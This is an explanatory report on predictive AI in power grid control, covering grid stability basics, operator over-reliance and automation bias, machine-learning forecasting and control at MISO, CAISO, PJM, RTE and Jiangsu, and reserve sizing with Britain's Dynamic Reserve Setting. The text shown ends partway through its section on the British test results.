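# Predictive AI in power grid control: short-term stability, hidden systemic risk and operator over-reliance

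## Balancing a grid, and what it means to over-rely on a machine

In power grid control, predictive AI is software that learns patterns from past data and uses them to estimate what the grid will do next, such as how much power a region will draw at six in the evening, how much its wind farms will produce, or which line will overload if another one fails. Grid operators, the organisations that keep supply and demand matched across a region, use these estimates in their decisions. Some of the software is a decision aid, which advises an engineer in a control room who decides whether to act. Some of it acts on the grid without a person approving each step, which engineers call closed-loop control. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of the Texas grid, predicts that machine learning will make forecasts more accurate and decisions at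 critical moments faster and better informed.

Critics worry that the same software could make large blackouts more likely, and that the people who supervise it will stop checking it. To judge either worry, readers need some knowledge of what keeps a grid running and how little a person can do in the first seconds after something breaks.

### Frequency, and what happens as it falls

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators and batteries must supply, at every instant, what customers consume plus what the wires lose as heat. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a primer from the organization that sets reliability standards for North America, compares an interconnection (a grid whose generators all turn in step) to a single large machine. The machine's speed is the grid's frequency, which is 60 cycles per second, or hertz, in North America and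 50 in Europe. When customers draw more than the generators supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, which slow down. They speed up when supply exceeds demand.

Frequency shows only whether the grid as a whole is in balance. A transmission line can be dangerously overloaded while the frequency is exactly 60 hertz.

Frequency wanders a little all the time, and the loss of a generator somewhere in an interconnection is, according to NERC, a daily event. What follows such a loss runs in overlapping stages. The first is inertia, the tendency of heavy rotating machines to keep turning. It stops nothing, but it sets how fast frequency drops:

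$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0 \, \Delta P}{2HS}$$

Here $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ the lost power, $S$ the combined rating of the machines still running, and $H$ their stored energy divided by that rating, in seconds. If a hypothetical grid with an $S$ of 50,000 megawatts and an $H$ of 4 seconds loses a 1,000-megawatt plant, its frequency begins to fall at 0.15 hertz per second. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics and add no inertia of their own, though their controls can imitate it with varying success.

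The governors respond next. These are devices on each generator that work like a car's cruise control. A typical governor has a "droop" of 5%, which means that a frequency drop of 5%, or 3 hertz, would raise the generator's output by its full capacity. A drop of 0.1 hertz therefore raises output by a thirtieth of capacity, or 20 megawatts for a 600-megawatt unit, if the unit has that much to spare. In NERC's example of a disturbance on the western North American grid, frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after the loss. Governors stop the fall but leave frequency below normal. Over the next one to ten minutes, central software restores it by signaling selected plants to raise or lower their output. Operators then rebuild the margin that the event used up.

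If these responses are too small or too slow, relays disconnect customers in blocks once frequency crosses preset thresholds. This under-frequency load shedding deliberately cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid. In North America the first block is commonly disconnected at around 59.5 hertz, which the invented grid above would reach in a little over three seconds if nothing else responded. If frequency keeps falling, power plants disconnect to protect their own equipment, as NERC (2019) warned in a petition about its frequency standard. Widespread blackouts can follow, because each plant that disconnects worsens the shortage for those that remain.

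No human being takes part in those first ten seconds. The operator's contribution is the condition in which the grid enters them.

### Reserve, the N-1 rule and the picture on the screens

Part of that condition is reserve, which is spare generation, storage or reducible demand that the operator holds ready to cover forecast errors and equipment failures. In the water analogy, a town on its own needs a standby pump as large as its largest working pump, while towns that join their pipes can share one. Some reserve is available within seconds, such as unused capacity on a generator that is already running, while a cold gas turbine needs ten minutes or more. Reserve costs money to hold, so a better forecast gives operators a reason to hold less of it.

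The N-1 rule requires that the grid keep working after the loss of any single major component. Suppose two identical lines run side by side into a city and each can carry 1,000 megawatts. Together they could carry 2,000, but if one failed, the whole flow would shift onto the other and overload it, so the operator caps the total at 1,000. The rule therefore leaves capacity idle every day to guard against a failure that may not happen. After a component fails, the grid may be unable to withstand another failure. Operators then have a limited time, commonly half an hour or less, to rearrange flows so that it can.

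Nobody can see whether the grid meets the rule by looking at it. Meters are noisy, some of them fail, and many quantities have no meter at all. Operators therefore depend on a state estimator, software that infers the present voltages and flows across a grid from incomplete and noisy measurements. In its textbook form it searches for the set of voltages $x$ that best fits all the readings at once, by minimising

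$$J(x) = \sum_i \frac{\left(z_i - h_i(x)\right)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $z_i$ is a reading, $h_i(x)$ is what that meter ought to show if the voltages were $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the meter's typical error. A good meter thus counts for more than a poor one, and a reading far from its expected value gives away a faulty instrument. A second program takes the estimate, removes one line or generator after another in simulation, and lists every loss that would cause an overload. The whole chain repeats every few minutes. Alarm software runs beside it and draws attention to any reading that crosses a limit.

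The estimator depends heavily on $h$, the model of which lines are connected to what. If the model shows a line in service that has in fact tripped, the estimator may fail to find any solution, in which case operators at least know they have a problem. But it may also find a plausible solution that is wrong. This is a silent failure, in which a system gives wrong, stale or missing output without any sign that something is amiss. Alarms can fail silently too, since a crashed alarm program can look the same on a screen as a working one when there are no alarms. Operators can telephone the substations and neighbouring control rooms when a tool is down, but they have no reason to call if they don't know about the failure.

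On a normal shift, operators mostly watch the grid and make small corrections. Where several control areas share an interconnection, they watch the area control error, which is the gap between an area's actual and scheduled exchange with its neighbours, adjusted for its share of correcting the common frequency. In a NERC example, an area scheduled to import 300 megawatts is importing 310 while frequency is slightly high, at 60.01 hertz. Because frequency is high, 5 of the extra 10 megawatts count as the area's share of bringing it down, so the area should generate only 5 more. Operators also approve maintenance, review the list of equipment losses that would endanger the grid, and shift generation to shorten that list.

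In an emergency, readings conflict, alarms arrive by the hundred, and the operator has to work out what has happened before deciding whether to start plants, open lines or cut power to part of a city. The operator needs a mental picture of the grid to do this, and whether they have one depends on what they did earlier in the shift.

### Why quiet years are weak evidence

Everyday stability means holding frequency, voltage and flows within limits through ordinary fluctuations and faults. Systemic risk is the risk of a failure that spreads through the whole grid. A badly run grid presumably does worse on both, but, for mostly arithmetic reasons, a good record of everyday stability is poor evidence that systemic risk is low.

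Averages hide the hours that matter. Imagine a new forecasting model that cuts the typical hourly error from 500 megawatts to 450, except in the ten strangest hours of the year, when its error is 5,000 where the old model's was 1,500. Across all 8,760 hours the average error still falls by about 9%. Every monthly report would record an improvement, and the grid would be more exposed than before in precisely the hours when it has least to spare. (The figures are invented. Whether real models behave this way is a question for the data.)

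Large blackouts are also too rare for operators to judge new software by counting them. Suppose that a grid suffers one every 25 years on average, and that the software doubles the rate. The chance of a decade without a blackout is about 67% at the old rate and 45% at the new one. A decade without a blackout is therefore only about one and a half times as likely if the software is harmless as if it has doubled the rate, which makes it weak evidence that the software is safe.

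The N-1 rule covers the loss of one component at a time, and a lightning strike on one line does not usually disable a plant 300 kilometres away. But a wrong forecast can leave every plant in a region short on the same evening, and a flaw in one widely used program can appear in several control rooms at once. Ordinary operation hardly tests for these simultaneous failures.

### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

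Psychologists studied people who supervise machines, chiefly in aviation and process plants, long before machine learning reached control rooms, and their terms apply here too. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as acting on the machine's output or letting it run without intervening. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a tool but have no time to open it, or distrust it but follow it anyway because there is no time to check. Operators' reported trust is therefore only indirect evidence of how much they check.

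Over-reliance is depending on an automated system more than its reliability in the situation warrants. A wind forecast may deserve near-complete confidence in a settled week but little as an ice storm arrives. An operator who relies on it just as heavily both times over-relies on it only as the storm arrives. In Lee and See's terms, this operator's trust has poor resolution, because large changes in what the machine can do produce small changes in how far the operator trusts it. Their review describes how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

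The opposite fault, under-reliance, is ignoring a system that would have done better than the operator. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit. A grid dispatcher might do the same by overriding a sound demand forecast every afternoon out of habit.

One bad outcome is weak evidence that an operator over-relied on a tool. An operator who follows a tool that is right 99 times in 100, and who cannot tell when it is wrong, will sometimes make errors without over-relying on it. Showing over-reliance requires evidence that contrary information was available to the operator, or that conditions called for a check nobody made.

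Automation bias is the form of over-reliance in which contrary information is available. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments with simulated flight and other tasks, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds.

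An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it. Suppose the security software has an outdated rating for a line and lists no dangerous losses. The line's measured flow, shown on another display, has been above its true limit for twenty minutes, but the operator does not check that display because the list is empty.

A commission error happens when a person follows automated advice without verifying it or despite evidence against it. For example, a decision aid forecasts steady wind and recommends shutting down a gas plant that serves as reserve. The operator approves the shutdown even though live readings from the wind farms are already dropping.

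The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of understanding and readiness that comes from supervising a process instead of running it. It develops slowly and is hard to see in any single decision. Skills fade without practice, attention slackens when nothing goes wrong, and people remember decisions they watched less well than decisions they made. If closed-loop software has managed a region's voltages for a year and then hands control back during a disturbance, an operator who is alert and properly sceptical of the software may still need several minutes to work out which devices it had switched and why.

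### Two hypotheses, and what would count against them

The first hypothesis is that predictive AI improves everyday operation while raising the risk of rare, large failures. Operating records that show no gain in forecast accuracy, cost or frequency control after a grid adopts such tools would count against the first half. The second half is harder to test, for the arithmetic reasons given above, so the useful evidence concerns the conditions that precede blackouts. The case for it would weaken if the worst forecast errors shrank along with the average ones, if operators kept their reserve when forecasts improved, or if breaches of the N-1 rule and near misses became no more common on grids that use the tools heavily than on similar grids that don't. Investigations that trace large failures to other causes on grids using such tools would also count against it.

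The second hypothesis is that the people who supervise these systems check them less over time, until they check less than the systems' reliability warrants. This would be less plausible if experienced operators checked more when conditions turned unusual, if they caught planted errors as often with the system as without it, or if professionals mostly erred towards under-reliance. A high rate of accepted recommendations would support the hypothesis only if some of those recommendations were wrong and the operators had the means to tell.

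Either hypothesis could be true without the other. A forecast can fail in a way that even the most vigilant operator would not detect, and operators can grow careless for years while ample reserve covers their mistakes. Both hypotheses can also be true while average performance improves. In one of Skitka's experiments, students with an automated aid handled more events correctly overall than students without one, but missed more of the few events that the aid failed to flag.

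## Where predictive AI is used in control rooms

The harm an error in the software's output can do depends on how far that output goes before a person checks it. Grid operators have used machine learning to forecast demand for more than twenty years, and those forecasts already influence which power plants run. Operators are mostly still testing it on tasks closer to the equipment. The clearest example of software that changes power flows without human approval is a set of controllers in France, which appear to use equations that engineers wrote rather than machine learning.

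### Demand forecasts

MISO runs the grid across a large part of the central United States. MISO (2024) told Indiana's utility regulators that its demand forecasts start from live load readings, which arrive every two seconds, and a weather forecast covering temperature, humidity, wind speed, cloud, sunshine and precipitation. MISO adds past load, figures submitted by market participants, and the type of day, since people use power differently on holidays than on ordinary Mondays.

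A linear regression and a neural network turn these inputs into megawatts. A regression adds the same amount for every extra degree. A neural network can fit a curve, so that an extra degree counts for a lot on a hot afternoon and for almost nothing on a mild one. In its simplest textbook form the network computes

$$\hat{L} = b + \sum_j v_j \, g\Big(c_j + \sum_i w_{ji} x_i\Big)$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the forecast load, the $x_i$ are the inputs and $g$ is a fixed function that does the bending. Training adjusts the other numbers until the formula reproduces past load as closely as it can.

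MISO makes two such load forecasts for its control room. One covers the next six hours in five-minute steps, and MISO updates it every five minutes. The other covers the next seven days in hourly steps, and MISO updates it every fifteen minutes. Staff can adjust the forecasts by hand before MISO sends them out, and the customers who receive them send back comments. An operator planning for 6 p.m. tomorrow therefore sees a single number for that hour, which may have changed since they last looked.

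MISO uses the forecast to help decide which plants run. It commits some of them more than 16 hours ahead and others between 4 and 16 hours ahead. Within the last three hours, only units that start quickly are useful, and after that a market matches supply to the forecast every five minutes. If the earliest forecast is too low, a plant that needs a day to warm up can't start in time.

Staff formally have the final say, but the two schedules together produce nearly 37,000 load values a day, and nobody reads them all. Staff can step in only when something looks wrong to them, and the five-minute market uses the values they don't change. So even a seemingly modest use of AI like demand forecasting already has a good deal of unsupervised influence. Other operators involve people more. One grid operator's spokesperson told S&P Global (2023) that its neural networks and other models inform human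 forecasters, who produce the final short-term forecast.

For over 20 years, ISO New England has used neural networks to forecast load up to a week ahead, according to Zheng in *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*. Zheng calls load forecasting the most successful use of machine learning in grid operations. ISO New England aims to keep its forecast error to 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% from June to August, or 270 and 390 megawatts on a load of 15,000 megawatts.

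The looser summer goal fits what MISO reports about weather. A one-degree error in the temperature forecast can throw its load forecast off by up to 2,000 megawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, and load is most sensitive to temperature in summer. A better load-forecasting model cannot remove this error, because it comes from the temperature forecast the model takes as input.

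MISO has staff who monitor the forecasts, raise alerts and fix faults. If the software stopped, they would have some time to respond, because the last hourly forecast would still cover most of the week and the last five-minute forecast would cover six hours, though both would grow stale. MISO should therefore be able to get through an outage, provided somebody notices it.

A model whose accuracy slips gradually is harder to deal with, because it is difficult to tell when to switch to a backup or retrain it. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem at PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states and the District of Columbia. Alarms and dashboards help only if someone has time to respond to them.

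PJM ended one forecasting project because the team of volunteers behind it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain the model. The team had found that XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, did very well at predicting the power that PJM exchanges with some of its neighbours, and had planned to put the model into service. I think ending the project reflects well on PJM, because an unattended model in daily use would have been worse than none.

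Forecasts of wind and solar output inform the same decisions. Some operators also use machine learning to help set reserves, according to *AI in power systems*, a brief from the Australian market operator AEMO on a 2024 meeting of six system operators.

### Assistants built on language models

Language models came to control rooms much later. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) developed a system called eGridGPT. Its first report on the system called it the first research effort to apply large language models to decisions in a grid control room. eGridGPT combines a language model with a digital twin (a running simulation of the real grid) and graphics that can change with the question. An operator might ask what would happen if a certain line went out of service tonight. The language model would pass the question to the simulation and present the results with a recommendation.

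The laboratory has since been renamed NLR. Its *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) lists as intended uses the automation of outage studies, at 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes, and the handling of alarms that arrive at 1,000 an hour. A person who spent five minutes on each scenario would need 83 hours. The alarms would arrive every 3.6 seconds on average, which leaves a person little time to think about each one.

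eGridGPT is a research platform, so no grid depends on it and nothing happens to customers if it stops. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, want rigorous testing, validation and human oversight before anyone relies on such tools. They are also hopeful that utilities will need fewer AI experts of their own, because developers can train a general model and pass it on for customers to adapt. PJM's experience makes me doubt this. Its volunteers had built a good model, and what they lacked was people to look after it.

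The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) has brought AI much closer to daily use for a narrower task. When a utility wants to take a line or a power plant out of service for maintenance, it files a request. CAISO staff check each request for mistakes and for its effect on the rest of the grid, and the details then go into market software and reliability studies. If staff miss a wrong date, a study may treat a line as available when a crew has disconnected it. The same kind of modelling error can lead a state estimator to a plausible but wrong answer.

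*Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes CAISO's prototype, Genie, built by the software company OATI. Genie flags anything unusual in new requests, identifies the transmission paths they affect, and recommends next steps based on written procedures and similar past cases. To answer a question, it searches CAISO's own records for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write an answer with references. This makes invented answers less likely and lets staff check the references, but it doesn't help when the search misses a relevant passage.

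That gap matters because much of the tool's value comes from reducing what people have to read. In Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, Abhimanyu Thakur of OATI said the software might pick out, from hundreds of documents, the three that matter for a day's 200 outages. A reviewer who reads only those three and misses a problem described in a fourth has made an omission error. In July 2025 CAISO's staff were testing the tool's component programs one at a time, and the first measure of success was how long staff took to review outages. Review time doesn't show whether reviewers still catch mistakes. To measure that, CAISO would have to plant some errors and count how many its reviewers find with and without the tool.

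Sources disagree on whether the tool is still a pilot. CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* describes it as one. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that it is now in production and analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the tool's vendor, and was reporting a conference talk by Gopinathan. In May, CAISO's *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026) mentioned only that CAISO was testing a new AI tool to monitor next-day capacity across the western areas it oversees, a function that Khuhro lists as live. The tool may have entered service between the two reports, or OATI may use the word "production" more loosely than CAISO does.

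Both companies agree that CAISO's staff make the final decision. If the tool stopped, the staff would presumably go back to reviewing requests by hand. Khuhro says this takes about 40 hours of analyst time for each day of outages, or a full shift for five people. That fallback would work as long as CAISO keeps five people who have the time and still know how to do the reviews.

PJM has been more selective about where it uses language software. It tried a chatbot that searches its public manuals and found it imperfect but promising. It also studied whether machine learning could identify outage tickets in which a utility is about to switch on new equipment. Staff currently do this check slowly and with errors. One algorithm struck a reasonable balance between false alarms and misses, but each company's tickets needed different preparation. Walter and colleagues report that PJM decided to keep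 staff doing the check.

### Learned substitutes for simulation

A recommendation is only as good as the estimate of what the grid would do if the operator followed it. Engineers get that estimate from power-flow software. For every point $i$ on the grid, the software must satisfy an equation of the form

$$P_i = \sum_j V_i V_j \left( G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij} + B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij} \right)$$

where $P_i$ is the power entering the grid at that point, the $V$s are voltages, $\theta_{ij}$ is the difference in timing between the voltage waves at two points, and $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ describe the line between them. (A second set of equations covers reactive power, which supports voltage.) The solver guesses the voltages, works out how badly the equations fail to balance, corrects the guess and tries again.

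To avoid this repetition, developers solve many cases in the ordinary way, then train a neural network on the results to predict the answer directly from the inputs.

Predictive AI is attractive because it could check many more cases. A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 possible single losses, which a control room can check, but about 50 million possible pairs. At a tenth of a second per pair, one processor would need 58 days to check them all. Software a thousand times faster would need less than an hour and a half. The developers of "grid foundation models" hope for a speed-up of that size. These models are large neural networks trained on general grid data, which users would then adapt to particular grids and tasks. In July 2026 the US government's Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to science and energy, made awards to develop them. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*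 (Larson, 2026) reports the ambition of studying billions of scenarios where engineers now study a handful. No control room runs on these models yet, so it has not been settled who would approve their output.

Planners got access to such software before operators did. The vendor ThinkLabs AI (2026) describes a trial with the utility Southern California Edison, in which a model trained on tens of thousands of simulated cases processed a year of hourly power flows for more than 100 circuits in under three minutes. If those figures are right, the model produced nearly 5,000 solutions a second. The utility's engineers spend about six hours on each customer's connection request, but each request takes 30 to 35 days because of the queue. Engineers working on a planning study also have time to rerun a doubtful result.

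A control room has less time, but it can check a neural network's predicted voltages by putting them back into the power-flow equations and seeing whether they balance, which takes far less work than solving the equations. An operator could also have the neural network rank millions of cases and send the thousand it ranks worst to the ordinary solver. The solver would catch false alarms, but it would never check a dangerous case that the neural network had ranked as harmless, and such a case could stay hidden until it occurred on the grid.

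### Control without approval

RTE, the French transmission operator, is building fewer new lines for wind and solar farms than it would need to carry their full output at all times. It accepts that it will sometimes have to cut their output and pays the producers for what they lose. RTE (2025) reports that it is installing automatic controllers to manage these cuts across a whole zone of the grid at once.

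An example from RTE (2018) shows what these controllers are for. A zone has wind farms that can produce 40 megawatts and customers who use 2. Two lines connect it to the rest of the grid, and each can carry 15 megawatts. Under the N-1 rule, the zone must stay safe after the loss of either line. Without a controller, RTE has to limit the wind farms to 17 megawatts at all times, which is the 2 used locally plus the 15 that one line can carry. With a controller, the wind farms can produce 32 megawatts while both lines work, and the controller cuts them to 17 only if a line fails. If the zone also has a battery that can absorb 8 megawatts normally and 23 after a failure, no wind energy is wasted.

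The middle option illustrates the first hypothesis fairly well on a small scale. It yields 15 extra megawatts in every windy hour, but it makes the zone depend on the controller when a line fails. If the controller has stopped without alerting anyone, 30 megawatts will flow through a line that can carry 15 until protective relays disconnect that line too. The damage would be local, since one zone is small. A fault in software that many zones share could do more harm if a storm broke lines in several of them.

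*New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes how RTE fits these controllers into the rest of its system. Software in the control centre uses forecasts for the whole grid to set targets, from days to minutes ahead. Each zonal controller covers about ten substations and acts within seconds to meet those targets. Protection equipment in each substation reacts in milliseconds and is the last resort if everything else fails. Operators can follow the zonal controller's actions on a control-room display, but nobody approves them individually. Parisot showed an example from actual operation, so at least part of the system is in service while RTE installs the rest.

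The controllers use model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead and then carries out only the first:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k, \quad |F x_k| \le f^{\max}$$

Here $x_k$ is the state of the zone at step $k$, $u_k$ is the controller's adjustment to wind output and batteries, and $\ell$ is the cost of that adjustment. The controller uses the matrices $A$ and $B$ to predict how the state will respond, and $F$ to convert the state into line flows, which must stay below their limits. After the first action, the controller measures the zone again and makes a new plan, so it can correct for errors in its earlier prediction.

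The prediction comes from a model of the grid. *Nonlinearity handling in MPC for Power Congestion management in sub-transmission areas*, a paper on this type of control, adds yes-or-no variables for effects that a linear model cannot represent, so that standard optimisation software can solve the problem. Because none of this is machine learning, the controllers are not predictive AI as this report defines it, and their record will provide little evidence of how learned controllers behave. Machine learning can still influence them if RTE uses it for the forecasts used to set their targets.

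The example of learned control comes from the Chinese province of Jiangsu. The idea goes back to *Grid Mind*, a project at GEIRI North America, a California research company owned by China's State Grid. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that the control actions engineers usually work out in advance fit badly when renewable output and demand keep changing. Shi and Wang (2019), in *Grid Mind*, made the same argument, citing the steep evening rise in demand on California's conventional plants and the North American blackout of 2003.

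In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions in a simulator and receives a score for each. For voltage control an action might be a change to a generator's voltage setting. The score goes up when voltages are within limits and less energy is lost in the wires, and it goes down when a line overloads. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* uses a method called soft actor-critic, which looks for the policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises

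$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha \, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

where $r$ is the score for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The second term rewards variety in the agent's choices, so that it doesn't settle too early on the first thing that works.

The developers installed a prototype in the control centre of the Jiangsu power company, where it exchanged data with the main grid software every five minutes and proposed actions in under 20 milliseconds. They tested it on snapshots of the real grid. Such tests show what the prototype would have done in real conditions, and a simulator estimates the effect. It is unclear whether the prototype ever changed a grid setting automatically. This wasn't necessary, because an operator could have approved every action within the five-minute cycle. If the prototype stopped, the company would presumably keep controlling voltage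 with its main grid software.

Learned control of this kind has not spread quickly. Di Shi, one of the two presenters of *Grid Mind*, later worked with ISO New England staff on the obstacles to adopting it. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) still describe its use in real operations as underexplored.

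Some smaller energy plants combine learned forecasts with predictive control. Bertret (2026), in *Contrôle prédictif et application en économie d'énergie*, describes such systems from the French company Purecontrol, with biogas production as one example. This is the company's own account, and problems at one biogas plant do not spread the way they can on a grid.

### The operators' case for adoption

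Grid operators mostly make the case for predictive AI by pointing to changes on their grids. MISO (2024) told a committee of Wisconsin legislators that new kinds of power plant and more frequent extreme weather are bringing uncertainty, variability and congestion on a scale it has not faced before. Much of the supply now depends on wind and sunshine, which operators cannot schedule. ERCOT wants to use machine learning to anticipate problems on the Texas grid that it now reacts to.

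The number of situations to study has also grown. Power flows that once followed a daily routine now depend on the weather in several places, so a study of a typical day covers fewer actual days. The people who do these studies may also know the grid less well. Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry research body, told the conference Khuhro reports on that operators face more data, more scenarios and faster change, often with less experience of unfamiliar conditions.

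I find this case for faster analysis persuasive, but an operator with less time to decide also has less time to check the software's advice. PJM faced this kind of time pressure during a severe windstorm in 2022. With 16 transmission outages and several limits under threat at once, it had to order a utility to cut off some customers before the next failure could set off a cascade. PJM's tools and procedures assume one failure and one overloaded element at a time. Researchers there later developed a method that calculates the smallest cut needed to relieve all the overloads together and uses machine learning to propose which local circuits to disconnect. It did well in tests, but PJM's staff concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before sending it out. In a storm like that one, the operator would have to do so quickly and would need better tools than PJM had in 2022.

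## Using better forecasts to hold less reserve

MISO now uses machine learning to help decide, hours or days ahead, how much spare capacity to hold in reserve. In a storm, an operator has to work with whatever reserve is already on hand. A smaller reserve saves customers money on nearly every day of the year, but it may leave the grid short on the few days when the forecast is badly wrong.

### How operators size reserve

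Nobody can afford to cover every conceivable forecast error, so operators choose how often they will accept being caught short. Let $E$ be the amount by which the grid turns out to need more power than forecast, and $\varepsilon$ the accepted chance of a shortfall. The reserve $R$ is then the level that satisfies

$$P(E > R) = \varepsilon$$

Statisticians call $R$ a quantile of the error. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.3%, the operator in effect ranks past errors from smallest to largest and holds enough reserve to cover all but the worst three in a thousand. If the errors follow a normal bell curve centred on zero, $R = z\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation (how widely the errors spread) and $z$ is about 2.75 for $\varepsilon$ = 0.3%.

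Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1,000 megawatts, so the operator holds 2,750 megawatts of reserve. A better model cuts the standard deviation to 800 megawatts, and the operator cuts the reserve to 2,200. But on a few unusual days, the standard deviation is 2,000 megawatts with either model.

| | Reserve | Chance of shortfall, ordinary day | Chance of shortfall, strange day |
|---|---|---|---|
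| Old model | 2,750 MW | 0.3% | 8.5% |
| Better model, smaller reserve | 2,200 MW | 0.3% | 13.6% |
| Better model, old reserve | 2,750 MW | 0.03% | 8.5% |

All the added risk comes from reducing the reserve, not from the better forecast itself. An operator who adopted the forecast and kept the old reserve would cut the risk on ordinary days to about a tenth and leave the risk on strange days unchanged. With the smaller reserve, the chance of a large shortfall rises by the greatest factor. On a strange day, the chance of being more than 2,000 megawatts short doubles, from 0.9% to 1.8%.

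The change again barely shows in the average. If one day in a hundred is strange, the overall chance of a shortfall rises only from 0.38% to 0.43%.

A shortfall in this sense means that the forecast error was larger than one layer of reserve, not that there was a blackout. The operator can still buy power from neighbours, pay large customers to use less, or draw on the separate reserve for the sudden loss of a power plant. But each of these steps leaves less to cover a plant that trips in the same hour.

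### Holding more on dangerous days

The example assumes that the operator holds the same reserve every day. A model that predicts how uncertain tomorrow will be can recommend more reserve for a dangerous day and less for a calm one. If it detected a strange day, it would recommend 5,500 megawatts, which brings the chance of a shortfall back to 0.3%. If one day in a hundred is strange, this raises the average reserve only from 2,200 megawatts to about 2,230. The operator would then be safer than before and still save most of the money.

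*Machine learning derived dynamic operating reserve requirements in high renewable power systems* (2023) uses neural networks to estimate the spread of forecast errors from prevailing conditions. The resulting reserves are usually smaller than those from existing methods, which saves fuel in most hours.

The second half depends on how many dangerous days the model recognises. If it recognises a share $p$ of them, the chance of a shortfall on a strange day is

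$$p \times 0.3\% + (1-p) \times 13.6\%$$

This falls below the old 8.5% once $p$ passes about 39%. A model therefore has to identify about two in five strange days to match the cruder method it replaced, and if it identifies fewer, the grid is more exposed than before. A later section explains why models miss such days. False alarms cost only money, but each would require 3,300 extra megawatts of reserve, which would put pressure on the operator to make the model less sensitive.

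### Britain's Dynamic Reserve Setting

Britain's system operator, called National Grid ESO until October 2024 and NESO since, has published enough about one such model to show how it made this choice. The operator previously used lookup tables. According to National Grid ESO's *ESO Reserve Reform* (2024), staff drew these up before each clock change from three years of past data, and for the whole season the basic reserve requirement varied only with the time of day and the type of day. A separate table covered wind.

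In 2021 the operator hired the Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy, to build a replacement called Dynamic Reserve Setting. Evans, Kalair and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, describe the first version. For every half-hour they added up the ways in which the grid could turn out short: power plants with less spare capacity than expected, less wind, smaller imports and higher demand. They then trained gradient-boosted trees, the same kind of model as PJM's XGBoost, to predict the level that this total would exceed only 0.3% of the time. Training minimises a lopsided penalty:

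$$\ell(E,R) = \begin{cases} 0.997\,(E-R) & \text{if } E > R \\ 0.003\,(R-E) & \text{if } E \le R \end{cases}$$

The model penalizes each megawatt of shortfall 332 times as heavily as each megawatt of excess, which pushes $R$ up to the required quantile. The method works even when errors don't follow a bell curve.

National Grid ESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2022) lists the most useful inputs, including the average wind speed forecast across the country and how much it varies from place to place, the expected output of small wind and solar farms, the previous day's demand, and whether the day is a bank holiday.

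Control-room engineers would not work with unexplained recommendations, so each one comes with a SHAP breakdown, which starts from a baseline and adds or subtracts megawatts for each input. For one half-hour on the evening of 2 June 2021, the baseline was 3,553 megawatts. The forecast for small wind farms added 473, the time of day subtracted 114, and several smaller adjustments brought the recommendation to 3,995.

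The engineers liked these breakdowns. An engineer who sees that the model has added nothing for wind on a gusty day has good reason to question it. But the breakdown only shows how much each input contributed to the model's number, so it won't reveal an important danger that isn't among the inputs.

Users of the dashboard described in National Grid ESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2023) can also choose a percentage chance of shortfall and see the corresponding reserve. This is an improvement on a lookup table, where the accepted risk is implicit. An engineer who picks 0.3% is relying on the model to estimate that probability correctly.

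The model recommends more reserve in bad weather. In the operator's illustration of a normal spring day, it recommends about 350 megawatts above the baseline at midday and 650 below it in the evening. On a stormy day, it recommends about 700 above and 50 below, so the storm adds about 350 megawatts at midday and 600 in the evening. Whether that is enough depends on how much forecast errors grow in a storm. Tree models also extrapolate poorly, because they combine values learned from past cases. For a storm worse than any in the training data, they will tend to recommend much the same reserve as for the worst storm in that data.

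### What the British tests found

Evans and colleagues compared the first version with the old method on data from January 2018 to September 2021. The grid needed more than the recommended reserve in 0.43% of half-hours, compared with 2.66% under the old method. The average shortfall was about half as large, and the worst was 1,490 megawatts instead of 4,406. Average reserve hardly differed, at 3,546 megawatts for the first version and 3,536 for the old method, so the whole improvement was in fewer and smaller shortfalls.

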